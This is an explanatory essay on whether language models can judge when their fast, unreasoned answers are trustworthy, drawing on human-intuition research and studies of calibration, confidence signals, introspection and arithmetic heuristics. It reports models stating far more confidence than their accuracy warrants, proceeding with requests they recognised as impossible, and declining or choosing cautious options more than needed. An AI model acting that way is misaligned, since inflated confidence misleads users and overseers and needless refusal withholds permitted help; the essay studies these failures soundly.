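# Can a language model know when its fast pattern-matching can be trusted?

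## When a fast judgement deserves trust

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict what text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can write out intermediate steps before answering a question, or it can give a *fast answer*, which comes straight away without written reasoning. Many fast answers are correct because patterns in the training text also hold in the world. Others are wrong but sound just as plausible, and researchers call these *hallucinations*. People who rely on these systems would like to tell the good fast answers from the bad ones before checking them. The obvious places to look are the probabilities the model computes, the activity inside it, and its own statements about how sure it is.

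A fast answer is one given without visible reasoning, though it can still involve a good deal of computation. Recent models solve some hard problems this way, but fast answers to some very easy questions are wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning, goes through the word letter by letter and gets the count right. The question is difficult partly because these models receive text in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. How hard a question looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's fast answer will be right.

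### The two conditions for skilled intuition

Psychologists faced much the same problem with human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were mostly right. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found little to disagree about.

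Both accepted the view of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that intuition is simply recognition. A situation offers a cue, the cue gives access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, which are things a person could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

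Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot a life-threatening infection in an infant before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers drew out the cues by taking the nurses through specific cases. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The infants showed real early signs of infection, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them.

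Experts who forecast political events years ahead fail the test. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They argue that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so the specialists had nothing to learn from experience. Uncertainty alone does not rule out such learning. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game, despite the luck involved, because good bets pay off over many hands.

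People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing hands in between, so the predictions kept coming true because the examinations spread the disease. Robin Hogarth calls this a "wicked" environment, one where feedback is misleading, poor or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful.

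Kahneman and Klein think the physician could not have noticed from the inside that something was off. They see "no subjective marker that distinguishes correct intuitions" from the products of a bad rule of thumb. Usually one response comes to mind, with no indication of its source. How sure a person feels often depends on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so weak evidence that repeats itself produces strong conviction. Kahneman had experienced this as a young army psychologist assessing candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he had understood each candidate.

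Confidence can match accuracy when people get regular, prompt feedback. When American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, according to a study described by Larrick and Feiler (2015) in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Forecasters make a prediction every day and learn within 24 hours whether it was right. Kahneman and Klein also accept that experts can often recognise an unusual case, but they attribute this to skill at reading the situation, which they distinguish from the ability to trace the source of one's own judgement. A physician may see that a set of symptoms fits no known illness and still not know which of yesterday's confident diagnoses relied on a misleading cue. Kahneman and Klein advise setting aside the feeling of confidence and examining the environment and the judge's history of learning it.

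### Environment, practice and feedback for a language model

Simon's account of recognition sounds a lot like a description of a language model's fast answer. Much of the comparison holds, though the two conditions may not apply to models unchanged.

A model's environment is the text it was trained on and, later, the questions that users type. Its cues are patterns in wording. A set of questions is a *valid domain* if the regularities the model learned in training still lead to correct answers there. A *shortcut* is a learned cue that often predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer correct.

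Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind when the setting where a person learns matches the setting where the person applies the lesson. In their running example, a personnel manager learns how well a test predicts job performance, but sees only the performance of applicants who scored high enough to be hired. For a language model, the two settings are the training corpus and the question at hand. The corpus has similar gaps, since writers rarely state what every reader takes for granted.

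Practice is where models look strongest, and the total is indeed enormous. It is also very uneven. Einstein's birthday turns up again and again, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for facts of this sort, which follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from text prediction should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, so long as its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. (The exact bound subtracts small terms, one of which shrinks as the data grow.)

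A language model gets feedback in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next piece of text and the training procedure corrects it immediately, over and over. This feedback is faster and more exact than a nurse's. Post-training then adjusts the model using graded answers and human preferences, and Kalai and colleagues see a fault in this stage. Nearly all of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Unlike a weather forecaster's feedback, this scoring doesn't penalise false certainty. A guess can only raise the score, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up rewarding bluffing.

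The comparison breaks down more deeply in pretraining, where feedback measures exactly how well the model predicts the text but not whether the text is true, and text can repeat an error as easily as a truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, isolated the effect by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. Krestnikov compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the probability it gave every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies would put 50% on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) put 59% there, a real but modest preference for the truth. When all the errors followed a single consistent false rule,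 the preference disappeared, and it did not return in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

The experiment used small models and formal problems, and the models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, so nobody yet knows exactly which errors persist. Post-training also removes some common misconceptions from commercial systems. Still, the experiment shows that the training objective on its own leads models to discount scattered mistakes but keep systematic ones.

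People also learn from text. Larrick and Feiler point out that most expertise depends on collective knowledge, which can be wrong for centuries, as physicians were about bloodletting. But a medical student later treats patients and has at least a chance of noticing such an error, while a model in pretraining has only more text to learn from.

At least one earlier paper, *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), applied Hogarth's terms to language models. It classes looking up records as a kind environment. Its example of a wicked one is a shopping chatbot whose customer leaves abruptly after seeing its recommendations, since the chatbot can't tell from this whether the customer was annoyed, distracted or undecided. The example is good, but the paper also claims that language models cannot succeed in wicked environments at all. That is too strong, because models get many questions with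 misleading cues right, as the car-wash experiments below show.

Fast judgements are harder to assess when they span many domains. Kahneman and Klein observe that expertise is usually "fractionated". An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. A language model answers in the same even prose about nearly everything, which hides where its skill stops, so trust in its fast answers has to be specific to a domain.

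### Three kinds of invalid domain

**The subject is unfamiliar.** Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Someone could look up the correct date, but the model had too little information about it and produced answers that were right only in format.

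**The cue is familiar but misleading.** In February 2026 a question spread across social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The cue is strong because short distances usually do mean walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put the question to seven open-weight models, using six phrasings and a distance of 100 metres. Six of the seven preferred walking every time. The subject is familiar, but having read about so many short walks makes a model more likely to get this question wrong.

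**The outcome is hard to predict from any cue.** One example is whether a company's share price will rise next month. Larrick and Feiler distinguish valuing a company, which is learnable because earnings and market conditions are informative, from predicting the next change in its share price, which is close to hopeless because the price already reflects what traders know. More training text would help a model with the birthday question but would do almost nothing for this one. The best available answer is a probability near one half, and forecasting studies can test whether models give one.

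A domain this noisy can still count as "kind" in Hogarth's scheme, because random noise doesn't bias judgement in any particular direction, though it leaves very little to learn.

The three kinds may leave different traces inside a model. The birthday answers varied widely, so asking again would have exposed the guess. The car-wash answers agreed with each other, so a test that treats disagreement between repeated answers as a warning would catch the invented birthday but accept the advice to walk to the car wash.

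### What "know" could mean

Whether a model can know that its fast answer is unreliable depends on what "know" means. The word could mean at least three things here.

A model might *hold* a usable signal, meaning that some quantity in its computation differs between its correct and incorrect answers, whether or not it affects the output. A *confidence signal* is any quantity taken from a model to estimate whether its answer is correct. A good one should match the true rate of correct answers (calibration) and rank correct answers above wrong ones (discrimination). Kahneman and Klein's pessimism may not transfer to models, because they were writing about what people can detect in themselves. Researchers can examine a model's internals by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier work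 found signals about accuracy inside models.

A model might act on the signal by declining to answer, reasoning at greater length or checking a source. Kalai and colleagues propose test instructions that specify when a model should answer. The instructions state a confidence level *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being correct is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model that acts on a good signal would answer "I don't know" when asked about obscure birthdays.

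Or a model might *report* the signal, by stating a percentage or adding a warning.

A model can notice that a request is impossible and still go ahead with it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, and included numbers that invite a calculation. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and refused on 27% of the items, but on another 44% it noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. The items were deliberately selected because they trip models up, so these rates would be far lower in ordinary use.

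Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a less obvious version of this failure. Their questions describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add one fact that rules out one of them. Models often picked the wrong person even when they answered correctly about the deciding fact on its own. Both experiments concern knowledge about the task (lighters need air, this physicist did not formulate relativity), and a model's knowledge of its own reliability could behave differently. But a model that fails to use a fact it has just stated seems unlikely to use a faint signal of doubt reliably.

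A model can also behave correctly without any signal that the question calls for it. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes a hidden constraint, for instance by changing a couch that someone must transport into a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every trial where the constraint applied, but also in 18% of the trials where it was gone, compared with about 10% for human raters. A model that was cautious on every question would do just as well on the hard ones, so a test of whether a model knows its limits has to include questions where the fast answer is fine.

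## How a model's confidence is measured

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities measure which text is likely to come next, but a user wants to know whether the answer is true. Researchers have tried about half a dozen ways to estimate that. Some need only the model's written replies, which anyone can collect. Others need its probabilities or internal activations, which companies that sell access to a model often keep private.

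### Probabilities attached to an answer

The simplest signal is the *answer-token probability*. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and measures the probability of the most likely letter as the next token. If that letter is B and its probability is 0.8, the confidence is 0.8. Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "The", so many researchers divide the letter's probability by the total for all the valid letters.

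Researchers may also apply *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores *z* by a constant τ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, giving softmax(*z*/τ). When τ is above 1, the probabilities move closer together, so an overconfident model gives less extreme probabilities while its preferred answer stays the same.

Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score low just for being long. Some researchers average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this has little theoretical justification. They also describe a worse problem, which is that different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability between them. Each wording can then score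 low even when nearly all the probability is on Paris as the capital of France.

*P(True)* avoids this problem by using a second question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had the model write an answer. In a new prompt, they then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "(A)", so it is read from a single token however the model worded its answer. The method works better on short answers when the prompt also lists several other answers sampled from the model for comparison.

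### Agreement between repeated answers

A developer can also ask a model the same question several times, sampling each token at random according to the model's probabilities so that the answers can vary. The confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would score one third. A program can compare numbers or option letters exactly, but sentences that mean the same thing rarely match word for word.

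Kuhn and colleagues deal with this by measuring disagreement between meanings, which they call *semantic entropy*. The method samples several answers and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a small language model trained to recognise implication makes that judgement. The probability of a meaning *c* is the sum of the probabilities of the answers *s* in its cluster, given the question *x*:

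*p*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *x*), summed over the answers *s* in *c*

SE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) log *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over the clusters *c*

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the meanings spread out. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94. But the first two answers now form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, so semantic entropy drops to 0.33.

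Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that counts how many of the sampled answers fall in each cluster, so it works on models whose probabilities are hidden. The clustering can still go wrong. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method flagged the answers as conflicting even though the dates are compatible.

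### Stated confidence, probes and track records

*Stated confidence* is the signal users know best. The model is given the question, usually with its answer, and asked to rate how likely the answer is to be correct. A program then extracts a number or a phrase such as "almost certain" from the reply. This needs no special access, but the reply may contain nothing to extract. With one of the prompt wordings that Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tried in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about the sentiment of film reviews contained a usable number.

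A *probe* bypasses the reply. Researchers run the model on many questions, grade its answers and save its activations, often at the last token of the question, before it has answered anything. For an activation vector **h**, they fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

*p*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

matches the grades as well as possible. On a new question the formula gives an estimated probability that the answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a close relative called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the share that would be correct. Both methods need graded examples, and a later section covers what happens when new questions come from a different domain.

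A probe that predicts well may rely on little more than the question's wording. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on small Qwen models to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. They also trained a classifier that used only which words the question contained. At the first layer where the probe was informative, it did no better than the word classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions.

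All of these signals use only the current question and answer. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also uses the model's record. It finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and computes how often the model was right. The model then reads some of that record and states its confidence again, and the method averages this new confidence with the success rate. Across benchmarks in reasoning, code and images, the method ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it required the model to generate only one answer. This is close to Kahneman and Klein's advice for judging human experts, but it works only if someone has already graded similar work.

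### Calibration and ranking

Researchers judge a signal on two properties that can come apart. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that are each ten points wide, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|, summed over the bins *b*

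The usual measure of discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, is *AUROC*. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. Three invented signals could rate those answers as follows.

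| Answer | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 2, correct | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 3, correct | 60% | 30% | 97% |
| 4, wrong | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| 5, wrong | 60% | 50% | 94% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 60% | 96.6% |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Signals A and B both average 60%, exactly the model's accuracy, but neither helps to find the two errors. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and signal A rates both answers equally in all six. Signal B rates answer 1 above both wrong answers, answer 2 above one and answer 3 above neither, so it ranks three of the six pairs correctly. Binning the answers reveals B's mistakes but gives A a perfect score. Signal C is overconfident by 37 points, yet a user who accepted only answers above 96% would keep the three correct ones and reject the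 other two. However, the user would have to grade some answers first to know that 96% is the right cutoff.

Real signals behave like these. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After adjustment on separate questions, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but also half the *resolution*, a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Stated confidence stayed near the average, much like signal A.

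In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model estimated its chance of resolving them at 62% on average but resolved 10%. Its AUROC was still 0.714, meaning that it tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it resolved than to those it didn't. That figure is rough because there were only about nine successes.

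The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Confidence is easier to get right on some tasks than others. Psychologists correct for this by dividing meta-*d*′, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong, by *d*′, which measures performance on the task itself (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*).

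Small choices in the calculation can also change ECE, so comparing figures from different papers is risky. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE with and without dividing each answer letter's probability by the total for all valid letters. The result changed by 0.149 on average, and in one test of Mistral-7B it fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

### From "mostly know" to a mixed record

The optimistic case began with Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt included the lettered options. Larger models were better calibrated. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the rest. P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer, reached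 an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reported some large exceptions to its main finding. When the last option in a multiple-choice question was replaced with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model was biased against choosing it. This version is much closer to what a user needs, because the model has to judge whether any option is right instead of only comparing them. P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, also tended to stay near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Models post-trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, although temperature scaling with τ = 2.5 largely fixed this.

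Repeated sampling then outperformed P(True), at least on the models of the time. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks, and semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. They claim to detect only *confabulations*, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Consistent errors, such as the car-wash advice, get low entropy.

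Stated confidence has a worse record on small models. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) concluded from earlier studies that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a large gap in calibration between the two measures. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly but stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B had an expected calibration error of 0.085 from its token probabilities and 0.625 from its stated confidence. The gap mostly disappeared or reversed on easier tests, so stated confidence was worst on the hard test, where a warning would have been most useful.

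Apple's on-device model is an extreme case. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the version that outside developers can build into apps, which has roughly 3 billion parameters, and found that its stated confidence was about 99% almost regardless of the question. The table gives AUROC for free-form answers to trivia questions and to school mathematics problems.

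| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Readers could not have spotted the errors from the text either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on fifteen visible features of the confident answers, including length, readability and hedging words, and it reached only 0.548. The stated confidence of three open models of similar size was just as uninformative on factual questions, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem isn't unique to Apple.

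Larger models can do better, but not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a probability with each of 200 multiple-choice answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and giving the true chance of being right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while it was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its ratings fell between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to rank answers by confidence. Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out.

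Ghosh and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether stated confidence measures one stable thing. They asked the Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, then for one of five phrases, then for a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalised errors. The three responses barely correlated, with coefficients of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, so newer ones may be more consistent, but responses to a single prompt wording are weak evidence about any model's confidence.

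### Whether models act on their confidence

Researchers might extract a good confidence signal from a model even if that signal has no effect on the model's behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010.

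GPT-4o first had to choose one of four options for each question, and the researchers measured its confidence as the probability of its answer token after temperature scaling. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones. The chance of declining fell by about 12 points for every ten-point rise in confidence, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. In a regression that also included the question's difficulty, its wording and how easily a search could supply relevant text, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other factor.

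Confidence was the best predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Declining more than half the questions raised accuracy on the rest to only 69.1%.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers used *activation steering* on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. They averaged the activations from 25 high-confidence answers and from 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally declined 28.2% of the questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

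Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining towards the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This breakdown deserves less weight than the overall effect. They picked the high- and low-confidence examples by the gap between the model's best option and the option to decline, so the steering direction partly encodes the choice between answering and declining. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of declining, which is almost the outcome they wanted to explain. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured its confidence before giving it the option to decline.

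In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o's confidence and the threshold influenced its choices about equally, but it declined more often than the instructions required. When its measured confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers used the best of 20 rewordings. In all four models they analysed, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, confidence predicted whether the model declined. They left out a Llama model because it declined only 4% of questions.

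The experiments make a good case that some models use a confidence signal, but the signal can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. As steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. About half of the additional answers must have been right, so when Gemma declined, it gave up nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones. A probe on its activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. In all four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, yet it helped predict when the models would decline even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities.

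### The dispute over introspection

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model's stated confidence may come from a separate evaluation of its answer, though they accept that their results don't prove it. Steering experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) support part of this. Changing the activations just after the answer changed the model's later confidence rating, while changing them at the answer's first token had no effect. The rating seems to depend on something the model computes around the time it finishes answering and retrieves when asked for the rating.

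Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such findings fall short of introspection. They require the model's report to depend on internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone (*privileged access*). They also require the model to represent its own states as states, for instance by representing that it guessed an answer. They do not think an effect on behaviour is enough. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large would often be right without examining anything.

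Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to earlier experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. When they based the labels on a direction in the activations unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

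In another experiment, researchers had reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when a concept had been inserted into their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards the concept. Four open models often reported an insertion anyway, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the original Claude model.

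None of this directly tests confidence in an answer, so it doesn't overturn the results on declining to answer. Kumaran and colleagues also controlled for features of the question, though a stronger classifier using the input might explain more than their controls did.

Other researchers have tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right. They were about equally good at judging Qwen's answers, and Llama was no better than Qwen at judging Llama's.

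Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage of probing a model's own activations. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's activations help predict whether another will be right. They trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and looked only at questions where one model was right and another was wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations did better than outside probes in every comparison, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It had no advantage on mathematics.

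Models may have more privileged access to their behaviour than to their accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict what it would do next more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. This finding doesn't show that a model can tell whether its answers are true.

A developer who wants to filter out wrong answers can use any signal that predicts them, whether or not it involves introspection. The dispute over introspection does affect where to look for that signal. Another model reading the same question may predict errors in mathematics just as well as the model's own activations do, but for factual questions those activations seem to hold a little information that the outside model lacks.

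## How learned shortcuts produce answers

A confidence signal can only reflect differences in the process that produces the answers. Researchers have studied this process in fast answers to short sums and simple factual questions. They have traced much of the process for sums down to single neurons, and have changed the wording of factual questions piece by piece to find which cues a model relies on.

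### One subtraction, many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. The models combined many narrow rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", rather than remembering sums from their training text or using a general procedure like the column method taught in schools.

Nikankin and colleagues use "226 − 68 =" as their running example. Llama3-8B has a single token for every number up to 1,000, so it must produce 158 in one step. A few components called attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text, and the second half of the model's 32 layers turns them into an answer. The researchers trained probes to read the answer from the activations, and the probes succeeded only at the last position, from about layer 16 onwards.

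The neurons in those later layers are mostly responsible for producing the answer. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it and another that determines which tokens' scores it raises. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

That neuron alone can't single out 158. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of results ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (These two are invented, but the researchers found neurons of both types.) The first neuron boosts 31 numbers. Of those, the second also boosts 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 gets a boost from the third as well. Every other number gets a boost from at most two of the neurons. The real model has far more neurons with messier rules, but it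 also adds up many small boosts until one answer has the highest score.

The researchers found the neurons that mattered by replacing one activation at a time with its value from a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the answers correct.

They then sorted these neurons by rule. The rules covered ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of equal numbers, and the rules for division also covered small sets of unrelated results. For each neuron and rule, a program compared the arithmetic problems to which the rule applied with an equal number of problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons followed at least one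 rule. The researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons and set the threshold by judgement, so the 91% figure partly reflects how many rules they allowed.

Ablation (switching neurons off) gives better evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

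### Where the rules stop working

The column method works for numbers of any size, but a bag of rules fails on some problems. On problems with numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the model failed when too few rules covered a sum, so they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons together gave the correct number a slightly smaller boost, either because some stayed inactive when their rule applied or because they put little weight on the right token.

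The model therefore used the same kind of mechanism to produce right and wrong answers. The size of the boost can't serve as a confidence signal, at least in this form, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) describe a rule whose limits are easier to see. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time from left to right. Column addition runs from right to left, so the models have to choose the first digit before they have worked out the carries. The paper proposes that they look just one digit ahead.

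Looking one digit ahead is enough to find the first digit of 147 + 293. The middle digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the last digits. Those add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that looks only one digit ahead can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

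The errors appeared where the rule predicted. Both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when looking one digit ahead was enough. When the middle digits added up to 9, Mistral's accuracy fell to 71–77% and Gemma's to 81–86%. A model with no information about the last digits would get only half of these right, so both models must have used some information about them, which means the proposed rule is a little too simple.

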